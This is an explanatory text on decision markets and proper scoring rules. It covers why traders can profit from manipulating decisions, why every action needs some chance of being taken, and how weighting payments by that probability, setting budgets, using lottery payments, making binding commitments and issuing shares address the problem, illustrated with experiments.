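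Incentives are harder to fix in a market than for a lone forecaster. A sponsor can pay a lone forecaster more when the chosen action succeeds, which gives the forecaster a reason to want the best action taken. But a trader is paid only for the improvement in score over the previous forecast. If an action's price is already right, the trader expects to earn nothing on it, however good the action is. Othman and Sandholm show that under any scoring rule, a trader can sometimes gain by exaggerating a worse action's chance of success.

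For example, suppose action A has a price of 0.6, which is correct, and action B has a price of 0.3, which the last trader believes should be 0.55. If the trader reports honestly, the decision maker takes A and the trader earns nothing. If the trader raises B to 0.61, the decision maker takes B. Under the Brier rule, the trader's expected profit is

(0.55 − 0.3)² − (0.61 − 0.55)² = 0.0589.

Unlike the solar trader, this trader is scored on the false forecast, but the penalty is small because 0.61 is much closer to the truth than 0.3 was. The same trick works under any strictly proper rule if A is only slightly better than B, because a forecast just above the truth scores better on average than one far below it. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still cites Othman and Sandholm's result as an example of why it is hard to base real decisions on such markets.

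### When the level of the score matters

When questions resolve at random, it doesn't matter what the sponsor pays for an unresolved question, as long as the amount is fixed. It does matter if the report influences whether the question resolves. Let r(p) be the probability that the question resolves after a report of p, and let c be the payment if it doesn't. The forecaster's expected payment is

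c + r(p) · [S(p; q) − c],

where S(p; q) is, as before, the expected score of a forecaster who believes q and reports p. If r(p) varies with the report, the forecaster has a reason to raise the chance of resolution when they expect a score above c, and to lower it when they expect a score below c.

Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the forecaster's incentives if a question is certain to resolve, but it can reverse them if the forecast decides whether the question resolves. Suppose a company will launch a product only if the forecast chance of success is at least 0.5, and pays the forecaster nothing if it doesn't launch. The table compares the Brier score with the same score plus one point.

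| Score after a launch | Belief | Expected payment if honest | Best report | Its expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.7 | −0.21 | Anything below 0.5 | 0 |
| Brier | 0.3 | 0 | Anything below 0.5 | 0 |
| Brier plus 1 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.7 | 0.79 |
| Brier plus 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Under the ordinary Brier score, a launch can only lower the forecaster's score, so anyone with doubts will try to prevent it. With the extra point, even a forecaster who expects the product to fail will recommend launching it. If the company adds exactly 0.25 instead, no report does better than an honest one. But a forecaster who expects failure then earns the same score for every report below 0.5, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

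Adding a constant to the score makes no difference in a market, because it cancels when the previous forecast's score is subtracted. Under the Brier rule, a trader who believes the probability is q and finds a price of p can expect to gain (p − q)² by correcting the price, if the decision maker takes that action. The trader therefore wants the decision maker to take the action whose price seems most wrong, whether or not it is a good action. In the energy example, the trader thought the price of solar was wrong by 1/3 and the price of wind was exactly right.

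A trader can only exploit this if they can predict how their report will affect the decision. The last trader knows which action each possible report would lead to, but earlier traders don't, because others may move the prices again. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) uses such uncertainty to keep people honest. In its model, people report at the same time without seeing one another's answers, so each thinks any decision is still possible. Under the paper's assumptions, honesty is then strictly best even with a deterministic decision rule. If forecasters can see the current prices, the decision maker has to create that uncertainty by giving every action some chance of being taken.

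### Do people manipulate these markets?

Teschner and colleagues tested the theory in two experiments on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. An automated decision maker's goal was to draw a black ball from one of two urns. Each urn held 100 balls, of which either 32 or 68 were black. Participants knew how many black balls were in each urn, and they traded in two markets, one per urn, that used the logarithmic scoring rule. Each person played eight rounds in about 15 minutes and earned around $2.50.

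The researchers made manipulation as easy as they could. They tested applicants on the rules and turned away nearly half, and the trading screen showed the expected payout in each market. In about half the rounds, the opening prices let a trader earn more from the market for the worse urn, which gave the trader a reason to get that urn chosen. Manipulation paid about five times as much as honest trading on average.

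In the first experiment, 398 people traded alone, each under one of four decision rules. The computer drew a ball from both urns, picked an urn at random, always picked the one with the higher price, or was more likely to pick the one with the higher price. The first rule served as the baseline because both markets paid out. The price error in the table is the distance between each market's final price and the true number of black balls in its urn, added over the two markets. It averaged a little over 33 points in the baseline group.

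| Decision rule | Participants | Change in price error when manipulation paid | Worse urn had higher price | Worse urn chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from both | 67 | Baseline | 17.4% | Not applicable |
| Random | 85 | −2.0 | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Higher price more likely | 134 | +5.8 | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always higher price | 112 | +5.7 | 21.8% | 21.8% |

As the theory predicts, the price errors grew only when the prices influenced the decision, in rounds where manipulation would be profitable. In the other rounds, the four groups were about equally accurate. The evidence is moderately strong. Both increases are about 2.2 times their standard errors, so they are significant at the 5 per cent level, but not at the 1 per cent level given in the paper.

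But the effect was much smaller than the theory predicts. If every trader had cared only about money, the worse urn would have finished with the higher price in almost every round where manipulation paid and the computer always followed the prices. The paper's regression results imply that this happened in roughly 27 per cent of such rounds by the middle of the session, compared with 19 per cent in the baseline group. Many participants were evidently not very good at trading, since they left the worse urn with the higher price about one time in six even when they had no reason to mislead anyone and knew how many black balls were in each urn. That lack of skill probably also kept them from working out how to profit from manipulating the price.

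Making the choice partly random did not reduce manipulation, and it led the computer to choose the worse urn 40 per cent of the time. Teschner and colleagues conclude that a decision maker would do better to follow the prices every time. That is reasonable for the rule they tested, but their result is little evidence about whether randomizing can make traders honest. It can do so only if the decision maker also divides each payment by the probability of the action taken. As the paper describes them, payments in the chosen urn's market were made in the usual way, without this division, so a trader could still profit by making one urn more likely to be chosen.

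The second experiment put 186 people into pairs. The computer chose an urn at random for 92 of them and chose the urn with the higher price for the other 94. A second trader makes manipulation riskier, because if one trader pushes down the price of the better urn, the other can buy at the low price and push it back up. In rounds where manipulation would be profitable, the average price error was 0.6 points lower when the computer chose by price than when it chose at random, with a standard error of 5.0.

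Teschner and colleagues interpret this as showing that a second trader eliminates manipulation, but the result is too imprecise to support that. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −10 to +9 points, which includes both no effect and an effect as large as the 5.7 points in the first experiment. A second trader may well discourage manipulation, but showing this would take a much larger experiment.

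Each round in the second experiment also ended at a known time, so a trader could still have changed the price in the last few seconds, when the other trader had no time to respond. Teschner and colleagues mention a real case of this at the American Civics Exchange, where people traded on political outcomes for cash prizes. The exchange didn't use its prices to make decisions, but it froze trading once a month and awarded prizes based on the prices at that moment. In the first month, it found that traders were manipulating prices just before the deadline, and switched to a random, unannounced closing time.

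Real decision markets could have more manipulation than these experiments or less. Traders outside the laboratory don't know the true probabilities, and no screen shows them which market would pay more, but they may have far more than $2.50 at stake and much longer to learn. Teschner and colleagues admit that even they felt tempted to trade honestly in their practice sessions, because the habit of pushing a price towards the truth is strong. But one skilled trader may be enough to make the final price wrong, even if almost everyone else in the market is honest.

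## Why must every action have some chance of being taken?

A trader can profit from manipulating a decision market because their report can change which forecasts are scored. The decision maker wants the forecasts to influence its decision, but it can choose the action by lottery, let the forecasts set each action's probability, and adjust each payment for the probability of the action drawn. Chen, Kash and colleagues proved in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011) that this makes honest reporting the best strategy for a myopic trader. They also proved that no payment rule can do so if the forecasts can ever reduce an action's chance to zero.

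A decision rule turns the final forecasts into a probability R(a) for each action a. The rule has full support if R(a) is above zero for every action, whatever the forecasts are. A decision scoring rule sets a trader's payment, which may depend on these probabilities as well as on the report, the action taken and the outcome. The market is strictly proper if a trader always expects a higher payment from an honest report than from any other, even if the other report would change the probabilities of the actions. Traders can't be sure how later traders will react to a report, so honesty has to be best however the report affects the final forecasts.

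### An action with no chance

Suppose the market on solar and wind energy closes with forecasts that give solar no chance, so that the company will certainly invest in wind. Two traders agree that wind has a 2/5 chance of making a profit, but one thinks solar's chance is 1/3 and the other thinks it is 2/3. Let S(wind, profit, X) be the payment for a report X if the company takes wind and makes a profit. Both traders expect X to earn

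(2/5) · S(wind, profit, X) + (3/5) · S(wind, loss, X).

Neither trader's belief about solar appears in this sum. The payment may depend on the forecast that X gives for solar, but both traders expect the same payment for any given report. Any report that is best for one is therefore best for the other, and it can't be the honest report of both.

The argument works for any number of actions and outcomes. A trader who believes that action a leads to outcome o with probability Q(a, o) expects a report X to earn

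Σ R(a) Q(a, o) S(a, o, X),

where the sum runs over every action and outcome. If R(a) is zero for some action, everything the trader believes about that action drops out. The proof places no restriction on S, so a cleverer payment can't get round it.

Othman and Sandholm had ruled out strictly proper payments for deterministic rules. This proof also rules them out in a market for many rules that involve chance. For example, it rules them out if a company with five options tosses a coin between the two with the highest forecasts, or if it chooses with equal probability among the options whose forecasts are at least 5 per cent.

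The proof establishes only a tie between honest and dishonest reports, and Chen and Kash (2011) point out in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* that in a market, a tie can leave nobody with a reason to correct a bad price. In the earlier example, a trader raised action B to 0.61 to get it chosen over action A, when B's true chance of success was 0.55 and A's was 0.6. A newcomer who knows both true chances earns nothing by lowering B to 0.55, because the decision maker then takes A and voids the market on B. The newcomer can earn about 0.001 points by lowering B to just above 0.6, but the decision maker then still chooses B, the worse action.

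### Dividing the score by the probability

Full support is enough as well as necessary. Take any strictly proper scoring rule s, and pay a trader

S = s(p(a), o) / R(a),

where a is the action that the decision maker took, o is the outcome, and p(a) is the trader's forecast for that action. The trader expects this combination of action and outcome with probability R(a) Q(a, o), so the expected payment is

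Σ R(a) Q(a, o) · s(p(a), o) / R(a) = Σ Q(a, o) s(p(a), o).

R(a) cancels, leaving the amount the trader would expect from separate prediction markets, one per action, that were all certain to resolve. An honest forecast for each action gives the highest total, and the trader can't raise it by changing the odds of each action being taken. The market also subtracts the previous forecast's score, but this creates no new incentive because its expected value doesn't depend on those odds either.

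Suppose the energy company takes the investment with the higher final price 90 per cent of the time and the other one 10 per cent of the time. As before, solar's price is 2/3, but the last trader believes its chance of profit is only 1/3. The trader agrees with the wind price of 2/5. If the trader reports honestly, wind has the higher final price and the company takes solar only 10 per cent of the time. If the trader instead calls wind hopeless, the company takes solar 90 per cent of the time.

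| What happens | Probability if honest | Payment if honest | Probability if calling wind hopeless | Payment if calling wind hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, profit | 3.3% | −6.67 | 30% | −0.74 |
| Solar, loss | 6.7% | 6.67 | 60% | 0.74 |
| Wind, profit | 36% | 0 | 4% | −12.80 |
| Wind, loss | 54% | 0 | 6% | 3.20 |
| Expected payment | | 0.22 | | −0.10 |

An honest report earns an average of 2/9, all from solar. The false report earns the same 2/9 from solar but loses 0.32 on wind, for a total of about −0.10. If the company used odds of 99 to 1 or 50 to 50, the individual payments would change but these two averages would not.

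The trader could tell a smaller lie by reporting 0.33 for wind, just low enough to rank solar above wind. This would lower the trader's expected payoff by only 0.0098, but nothing would offset that loss, because the trader expects 2/9 from the solar correction however likely the company is to choose solar.

The lottery alone would not have made honesty the best strategy. With the same odds but ordinary scores, an honest forecaster would expect to score 0.1 × 2/9, or about 0.02, while one who called wind hopeless would expect 0.9 × 2/9 − 0.1 × 0.32, or about 0.17.

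In their 2014 article, Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If the assistant is more likely to grade some questions than others, students will concentrate on those and neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing the graded question's mark by its chance. Suppose an exam has two questions and the assistant grades the first one 80 per cent of the time and the second one otherwise. A student whose answers deserve 8 and 6 marks receives 8/0.8 = 10 if the assistant grades the first and 6/0.2 = 30 if the assistant grades the second. The average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14, the same as if the assistant had graded both.

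When questions resolve at random, forecasters stay honest if the chance of resolution doesn't depend on their reports and is the same whatever the answer turns out to be. A decision market would break the first condition, because the reports influence which action is chosen. It still meets the second, because the lottery that chooses the action doesn't depend on how the action will turn out.

Traders can influence which market resolves, but they can't expect to earn anything by doing so as long as R(a), the probability of taking action a, is above zero for every action. The inverse-probability weighting that corrects for uneven resolution also removes the effect of this influence on expected payoffs.

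### A payment that works for one forecaster but not for a market

Earlier in 2011, Chen and Kash had worked out which payments keep a single forecaster honest under any given decision rule. They also showed that such a payment can fail in a market, even if the decision is random. In their example, a decision maker has two actions and takes each with a probability proportional to its forecast chance of success. A forecaster who reports p₁ and p₂ receives

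2(p₁ + p₂) − (p₁² + p₂²)

if the action succeeds, and −(p₁² + p₂²) if it fails. For a forecaster who believes that the chances are q₁ and q₂, the expected payment works out as

q₁² + q₂² − (p₁ − q₁)² − (p₂ − q₂)²,

so only an honest report gives the maximum.

Suppose the same payment rule runs a market with prices of 0.8 and 0.7, and a trader believes both are exactly right. The trader ought to leave them alone, but does best by changing both to 0.75. The two errors cost the trader 0.005 on average. The trader also pays the previous forecast's score, which is lower on average if the decision maker takes the second action. Making the prices equal raises the chance of the second action from 47 to 50 per cent, which reduces the expected payment by 0.01. The trader therefore gains 0.005 overall.

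Chen and Kash also show that another trader with the same beliefs would then leave both prices at 0.75, so the decision maker can no longer tell which action is better. They left open whether any random decision rule and matching payment would give good incentives in a market. The rule that divides the score by R(a), published later that year, solved this problem. Under the Brier score divided by R(a), the trader loses 0.005 by changing the prices from 0.8 and 0.7 to 0.75.

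### All the payments that work

Dividing an ordinary score by R(a) is one of many solutions. The 2014 article by Chen and colleagues describes them all. A decision rule and a payment together are strictly proper if and only if the rule has full support and the payment for a report X has the form

S = G(X) − G′(X) : X + G′(X)(a, o) / R(a),

where G is a strictly convex function. Here X is the trader's whole table of forecasts, with a row for each action and a column for each outcome. G assigns a number to each such table, and G′(X) is a table of slopes, one for each entry in X. The colon means that you multiply each entry in one table by the matching entry in the other and add up the results. G′(X)(a, o) is the single slope for the action that the decision maker took and the outcome that followed. R(a) comes from the final forecasts, which may differ from X if other people trade later.

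This is the general form of a proper scoring rule, with a table in place of a single list of probabilities and with the last term divided by R(a). Only the last term depends on what happened. In the trader's expected payment its R(a) cancels, leaving

G(X) + G′(X) : (Q − X).

As with an ordinary proper scoring rule, this is the height of a tangent at the trader's true belief Q, and it is greatest only when X = Q.

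To prove the converse, that every strictly proper payment has this form, let G(Q) be the amount an honest trader with belief Q expects to earn. For any fixed report, the expected payment is a linear function of the trader's belief. Since honesty is optimal, G is the maximum of these linear functions and is therefore convex. The slopes in the formula are the payments for each action and outcome, multiplied by R(a). The 2011 paper proved this direction only for payments that vary smoothly with the report, and the later article removed that restriction.

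If the payment is s/R(a), the first two terms of the formula cancel each other. They don't cancel if, for example, G is the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table and the slopes are twice those entries. The payment is then

S = 2X(a, o)/R(a) − (the sum of the squares of all the entries in X).

With this payment, a trader's forecast for an action affects what they receive even if the decision maker takes a different action. In the energy market, changing the wind forecast from 2/5 to 0 raises the sum of squares by 0.48, and the trader pays that amount whichever investment the company makes. If the trader believes wind's chance is 2/5, they expect to get only 0.16 back through the first term, so they lose the same 0.32 as before. A trader who believes the chance is 0 also pays 0.48 but expects to get 0.80 back.

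This version gives traders no reason to report honestly about an action that the company never takes. If the company never took wind, neither trader would get anything back, so both would do better not to touch the price. The formula also divides by R(a) whatever G is, which is why unlikely actions involve large payments.

### Which probability to divide by

Traders don't need to know the decision rule in advance. R(a) cancels whatever its value, so they only need to trust that every action will have some chance of being taken and that the payments will reflect that chance. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) makes the same point about full support. The decision maker can therefore wait for the final forecasts, choose any probabilities above zero, draw the action and then calculate the payments.

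But the probability in the formula has to be the one the decision maker actually used. Suppose the company announces the 90–10 lottery and divides by those figures, but always takes the investment with the higher price. The trader again earns nothing by being honest, and earns (2/9)/0.9, or about 0.25, by calling wind hopeless.

A smaller discrepancy can also bring the problem back. If the company divides by 10 per cent but takes the lower-priced investment only 5 per cent of the time, an honest report earns the trader 0.11. Putting wind at 0.33 earns 0.23, because the company pays too little on average for forecasts of the lower-priced investment and slightly too much for forecasts of the other. A manager could create such a discrepancy without intending to cheat. If the manager draws once more whenever the lower-priced investment comes up, its chance falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.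 Traders who expect this have a reason to manipulate the prices, even though the payment formula is correct on paper.

The theorem also assumes that traders are risk-neutral and care about the decision only because it affects their payments. Since the weighted payments give them no financial reason to prefer one decision to another, even a small outside interest can lead them to misreport. Suppose the last trader sells solar panels. By reporting a probability of 0.33 for wind, they can raise the chance of a solar investment from 10 to 90 per cent, losing 0.0098 points on average. This is worthwhile if a solar contract is worth more to them than about 0.012 points. The decision maker can make such a lie more expensive by multiplying all payments by a large constant, but that also increases the cost of running the market.

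### When there is only one forecaster

A single forecaster's report is also the final forecast, so honesty has to be best only when the decision maker acts on that report, rather than for every decision that later traders might bring about. In a few cases, this allows the decision maker to give an action no chance of being taken.

Chen and Kash's rule for two actions makes honesty strictly best without having full support. If a forecaster reports chances of success of 0.8 and 0, the decision maker never takes the second action. But a forecaster who believes that the second action has a 0.1 chance of success would lose 0.01 on average by reporting 0, because a higher report for either action also increases the payment for a success.

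Chen and colleagues (2014) prove that such cases are rare. If honesty is strictly best for a lone forecaster, the forecasts for which some action has no chance of being taken form a nowhere dense set. This means that any region of possible forecasts, however small, contains a smaller region in which every action has some chance. In the two-action example, if you plot each pair of forecasts as a point in a square, the exceptions are the points along two of its edges, where one forecast is exactly zero.

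Suppose that a whole region of forecasts gave some action no chance of being taken, and that two forecasters believed forecasts from that region that differed only about that action. If the second forecaster copied the first one's report, she would expect to earn exactly as much as the first does, because they disagree only about an action that nobody will take. Honesty is strictly best, so the second must expect to earn even more by reporting honestly, and therefore more than the first. The same reasoning shows that the first must expect to earn more than the second, which is impossible.

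A lone forecaster's payment has the same general form as in a market, with the extra condition that all the slopes for an action are zero whenever the action has no chance of being taken under the forecaster's report. Chen and Kash proved this directly, and Frongillo and Kash (2012) derived it in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* from a broader theorem that also covers auctions, where bidders report what something is worth to them. The broader theorem still applies if the decision maker accepts only certain forecasts, such as whole percentages.

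Chen and colleagues doubt that the exception will be useful in practice. A company that always wants the better of two investments would have to give the other no chance under nearly every possible forecast, and the theorem shows that honesty cannot then be strictly best.

### Whether prices reflect everything the traders know

The guarantee of honesty is still only myopic. Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a strictly proper decision market whose payments vary smoothly with the forecasts corresponds to a set of prediction markets in which each report has the same expected score, so a risk-neutral trader would be equally happy to trade in either. Weighting the payments therefore removes the incentive to manipulate the decision, but a bluff like Alice's in the coin-toss market can be as profitable as in an ordinary prediction market.

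This correspondence also helps show whether the final prices will combine all the traders' information, which economists call information aggregation. The 2014 article describes a standard model in which each trader has some private information, everyone agrees on how that information relates to the outcome, and people trade in a known order. Under these conditions, myopic traders in a strictly proper prediction market reveal all their information. If traders plan ahead, the price still comes to include all of it as the number of rounds grows without limit. Chen and colleagues credit this second result to Ostrovsky. It holds at every perfect Bayesian equilibrium, meaning that each trader plans sensibly at every stage given what the others' trades have revealed.

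Both results carry over to a strictly proper decision market if what traders know about one action reveals nothing about the others. For example, one trader might have studied the sunlight at the solar site while another measured the wind at a different site. The company could then treat the two markets as unconnected.

The results don't automatically carry over if one piece of information affects both markets. A trader who has learned that electricity prices will rise knows something about the profits from both solar and wind. They might give a false forecast for wind to mislead others about solar, then make money by correcting the solar price. Chen and Kash mention earlier work by Dimitrov and Sami on this kind of manipulation in pairs of related prediction markets. In 2014, Chen and colleagues left open the question of when a decision market would aggregate information that bears on several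 actions. Such information is probably common, because options that compete for the same budget often depend on some of the same facts.

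## What does randomizing cost?

A company that gives every action some chance of being chosen will sometimes take one it expects to be worse. If one action has a 90 per cent chance of success and another has 60 per cent, each percentage point of probability that the company gives to the second lowers its overall chance of success by 0.3 percentage points. The company can shrink this loss by making the worse action very unlikely. But it must divide each payment by the probability of the action it took, so the less likely the worse action is, the larger the payments may be when the company takes it.

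### Payments without a ceiling

The sponsor of an ordinary market scoring rule knows before the market opens how much it can lose. The quadratic score from the solar and wind market is 2p − [p² + (1 − p)²] for a forecast that gave probability p to the actual outcome. An opening forecast of 0.5 scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1, so the sponsor can lose at most 0.5 points. In a decision market with weighted payments, the limit is 0.5/R(a), where R(a) is the probability of the action taken. Chen and colleagues (2011) point out that if the decision rule lets some action's probability get arbitrarily close to zero, the sponsor's possible loss has no limit.

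Suppose traders can enter any price strictly between 0 and 1, and the chance of taking the lower-priced of two actions is (1 − d)/2, where d is the difference between the prices. If the markets close at 0.999 and 0.001, the company has a 0.1 per cent chance of taking the second action. If it does and the action fails, it owes the traders about 500 points. At closing prices of 0.9999 and 0.0001, it would owe about 5,000. Every action has some chance of being taken, so honesty is still the best strategy for a myopic trader, but no budget is sure to cover the payments.

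The traders' incomes also become less predictable. If the sponsor pays a score of s as s/r with probability r, the average is still s, but the variance is s²(1 − r)/r. For example, if the sponsor pays a score of 1 as 100 points with probability 1 per cent, the variance is 99 and the standard deviation is almost 10. A trader who made a hundred such forecasts in unconnected markets would earn 100 points on average, but would have a 37 per cent chance of earning nothing.

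### Working back from a budget

Chen and colleagues suggest choosing the probabilities to fit a budget. The average payment to the traders doesn't depend on the probabilities, so a company that wants the best average result should give its preferred action as much probability as the budget allows. Chen and colleagues call this rule approx-max.

Once the markets close, the company works out the largest payment that each action could require before weighting. Dividing this by the budget gives the lowest probability the company can afford to assign to that action. If these minimums add up to more than 1, the budget is too small. Otherwise, the company adds the remaining probability to the action it prefers.

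Suppose the markets for two actions use the quadratic score, open at 0.5, and close at 0.9 and 0.6. If the first action succeeds, its final forecast scores 1.8 − 0.82 = 0.98, which is 0.48 more than the opening forecast. If the second succeeds, its final forecast scores 1.2 − 0.52 = 0.68, a gain of 0.18. With a budget of 4.8 points, the minimum probabilities are 0.48/4.8 = 0.10 for the first action and 0.18/4.8 = 0.0375 for the second. The remaining 0.8625 goes to the first action, so the company takes it 96.25 per cent of the time. The table shows how the result changes with the budget, assuming the closing prices are correct.

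| Budget (points) | Chance of taking the better action | Chance of taking the worse action | Average loss in the probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 72.7% | 27.3% | 0.082 |
| 1.2 | 85% | 15% | 0.045 |
| 4.8 | 96.25% | 3.75% | 0.011 |
| 48 | 99.625% | 0.375% | 0.001 |

In this example, a tenfold increase in the budget cuts the loss to a tenth. Most of the budget usually goes unspent. If the company sets aside 4.8 points, it pays 0.34 points on average. It pays the full amount only if it takes the worse action and that action succeeds, which happens 2.25 per cent of the time.

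The formula fails when a market closes at its opening price, because the largest payment before weighting is then zero, so the minimum probability is also zero and the rule no longer has full support. Suppose the market for an action other than the preferred one opened at 0.5 and now stands at 0.6, and the last trader believes that 0.5 was right. If the trader moves the price all the way back, the company will never take that action, and the trader earns nothing for the correction. If they stop at 0.51, they can expect to earn 0.0198 points, almost the full 0.02 that the correction is worth. The company can fix this by also setting a small minimum probability, such as 0.1 per cent, that applies whatever the prices are.

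The budget covers only what the company might owe, but the traders may owe money too. If the company takes the worse action and it fails, the traders who moved that action's price from 0.5 to 0.6 together owe 0.22/0.0375, or nearly 6 points. The company has to collect this, or the threat of a loss won't discourage bad forecasts.

### Traders who dislike risk

The weights remove the incentive to manipulate the decision only for traders who care about their average payment and not about risk. In the solar and wind market with the 90–10 lottery, reporting 0.33 for wind instead of 0.4 lowers the last trader's average payment by less than 0.01 points. But it also makes solar the likely choice and cuts the standard deviation of the trader's payment from about 2.1 points to 0.8. A cautious trader might well report 0.33, and the company would then probably make the worse investment.

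One remedy is to pay in lottery tickets. Hossain and Okui proposed a rule of this kind in 2013, called the binarized scoring rule, and Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, explain and test it. The score determines the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize. In their experiment, someone who reports a probability q that an urn is red has a chance of 1 − (1 − q)² of winning $8 if it is red, and 1 − q² if it is blue. A forecaster who believes 0.8 and says so wins with probability

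0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.84,

while one who believes 0.8 but reports 0.7 wins with probability 0.83. Since the only possible results are $8 and nothing, anyone who wants the best chance of the prize should be honest, however much they dislike risk.

A decision maker can also use a lottery in which the weighted score sets the forecaster's chance of winning a prize, but that chance can't exceed 1. Suppose a lone forecaster's score lies between 0 and 1, and the least likely action has a 1 per cent chance. The decision maker must then multiply every score by 0.01 before dividing it by the probability of the action taken. If that action had a 99 per cent chance, even a perfect forecast wins the prize only about 1 per cent of the time. The lottery removes cautious forecasters' reason to lie, but the prize has to be very large to make the work worthwhile.

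Another common method is to ask several questions and pay for only one, drawn at random. In a 2018 paper on incentives in experiments, Azrieli, Chambers and Healy analysed when this works. Their main condition, monotonicity, is that a person prefers one set of prospects to another if it is at least as good whichever question is drawn, and better for some questions. An answer affects the payment only if its question is drawn, so a person who meets this condition should give their best answer to each. They also can't use one answer to hedge against another.

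Each question must still have a payment that would make the person answer honestly if it were the only question. The draw must also be independent of the answers, so the result can't be applied directly to a decision market.

### When explaining the incentives makes people less honest

Danz and colleagues tested whether people report honestly under the lottery-ticket rule. They showed students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability that a red urn would be selected, such as 8 in 10, and asked them to report the chance that the selected urn was red, so the right answer was on the screen. All the students were told that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning, but only some could see how each report would change their chance of winning. Each group had about 60 students, who did the task for ten rounds.

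| What the students learned about the payments | False reports | False reports when the true probability wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| The chance of winning for each colour | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Half the students in the first group were accurate in every round, compared with 15 per cent in the second. When the true probability wasn't 50 per cent, most of the second group's false reports were too close to 50. The payment rule may explain this. A student who reports 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers their overall chance of winning by one percentage point, but raises their chance of winning if the urn turns out to be blue from 36 to 51 per cent. A report of 0.5 gives a 75 per cent chance whichever urn it is, and some students wrote afterwards that they had chosen it for that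 reason. Risk aversion, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict who would misreport.

Students in another group started without the figures but learned their chance of winning after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review experiments on this subject in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the most popular ways of paying people for their beliefs discourage honest answers in practice.

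This is good evidence that a correct formula isn't enough to make people honest, although the task was artificial and the prize was small. A sponsor could say only that honesty is best and give the details on request. Just one of the 60 students who weren't given the figures asked for them. Withholding the details would be harder in a decision market, because traders have to trust that the company will weight the payments correctly, and experienced traders will probably want to see how.

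### Will the manager follow the draw?

The traders must also believe that the company will take the worse action if the draw requires it. Chen and colleagues describe a manager who must be willing to hire a slower software developer, which they call "simply not credible behavior". Once the market has closed, the manager has the forecasts and gains nothing more by obeying the draw. Chen and colleagues think decision markets will probably need a more credible design before anyone can use them in practice.

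Public randomness prevents the manager from secretly drawing again, but not from openly ignoring the result. Before trading starts, the company can publish its decision rule and promise to use a number it doesn't control, such as the result of a particular national lottery draw. The draw has to take place after the market closes, because traders who knew the number in advance could work out which action each set of prices would lead to. Afterwards, anyone can check which action the rule selected.

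The company therefore needs to make a binding commitment. It could sign a contract that gives an outsider the power to carry out the decision, or pay a deposit that it loses if it disobeys. The deposit would have to be large compared with the average cost of randomizing. Suppose that success is worth $1 million and the company uses the 4.8-point budget from the earlier example. Before the draw, the chance of having to take the worse action costs the company $11,250 on average. But if the draw selects that action, obeying it costs $300,000, so a deposit smaller than that might not be enough.

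A contract would also need to define what counts as taking the action. A manager who had to hire the slower developer could comply and then give most of the work to someone else. Commitment is therefore easiest when decisions are small and frequent, or when the decision maker would learn something useful from any option.

### Shares that pay more for unlikely actions

Most traders are used to buying shares rather than submitting tables of probabilities. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, outlined a way to build the weights into shares, and *Securities Based Decision Markets* worked it out in full. Each share is tied to one action and one outcome. If the company takes that action and that outcome follows, the share pays 1/R(a). Otherwise it pays nothing, and the buyer gets no refund even if the company chose a different action.

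R(a) cancels from the average payment, as it does with weighted scores, so a trader should buy when the price is below their own probability of the outcome, as in an ordinary prediction market. In the example with closing prices of 0.9 and 0.6, a share in the worse action's success costs about 0.6 points. It pays 26.7 points if the company takes that action and it succeeds, which happens 2.25 per cent of the time, so the average payment is 0.6 points.

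The paper proves that traders can expect to earn the same as under the weighted scoring rule, although the payments differ. A trader who only buys shares can never lose more than they paid for them, so the company doesn't need to collect debts afterwards. But the company can no longer know its largest possible loss in advance. Suppose a trader buys one share in the worse action's success and one in its failure. Together they cost exactly 1 point and leave the prices unchanged, but they pay 26.7 points if the company takes that action. A trader who bought a thousand pairs would have a 3.75 per cent chance of being owed almost 27,000 points.

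Wang's solution is to buy insurance from an outside insurer, who charges a premium of I for an action and pays I/R(a) if the company takes it, breaking even on average. If the company spends everything it receives for each action's shares on this insurance, its largest loss no longer depends on how many shares it has sold. The later paper shows that with enough insurance, the largest loss doesn't depend on the action probabilities either. In the example, the company could lose at most 0.48 + 0.18 = 0.66 points, however unlikely the worse action was. The insurer would carry the rest of the risk and would presumably want a fee, as the paper acknowledges.

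### Choosing experiments to replicate

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, used such shares to choose which studies to replicate. They identified 41 social science experiments published in *PNAS* between 2015 and 2018 that had recruited participants on Mechanical Turk. They planned to replicate the 12 studies with the highest final prices and the 12 with the lowest, plus 2 drawn at random from the other 17.

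The traders were researchers and doctoral students, and each received 100 tokens worth $50. Over two weeks in November 2021, 162 of them made 4,412 trades. A correct share in a study in the top 12 or bottom 12 paid one token. A correct share in either of the two randomly chosen studies paid 17/2 = 8.5 tokens, and shares in the 15 studies that nobody replicated paid nothing. In the earlier projects that *Predicting replicability* analyses, every share in a successful replication had paid one token.

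This meets the theorem's two main conditions. Every study had at least a 2/17 chance (about 12 per cent) of being replicated, and the payments were divided by the right probabilities. The theorem concerns a decision maker who takes one action, and this team took 26 at once, but the chance of selection still cancels because each study's payment depends only on its own chance of selection and its own result.

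The commitment was also unusually credible. The researchers publicly registered the selection rule before they collected any forecasts, told the traders about it, and completed all 26 replications. Following the draw required them to run two replications that the prices hadn't selected, but these still produced useful scientific results, whereas a company that has to make a bad investment gets much less in return.

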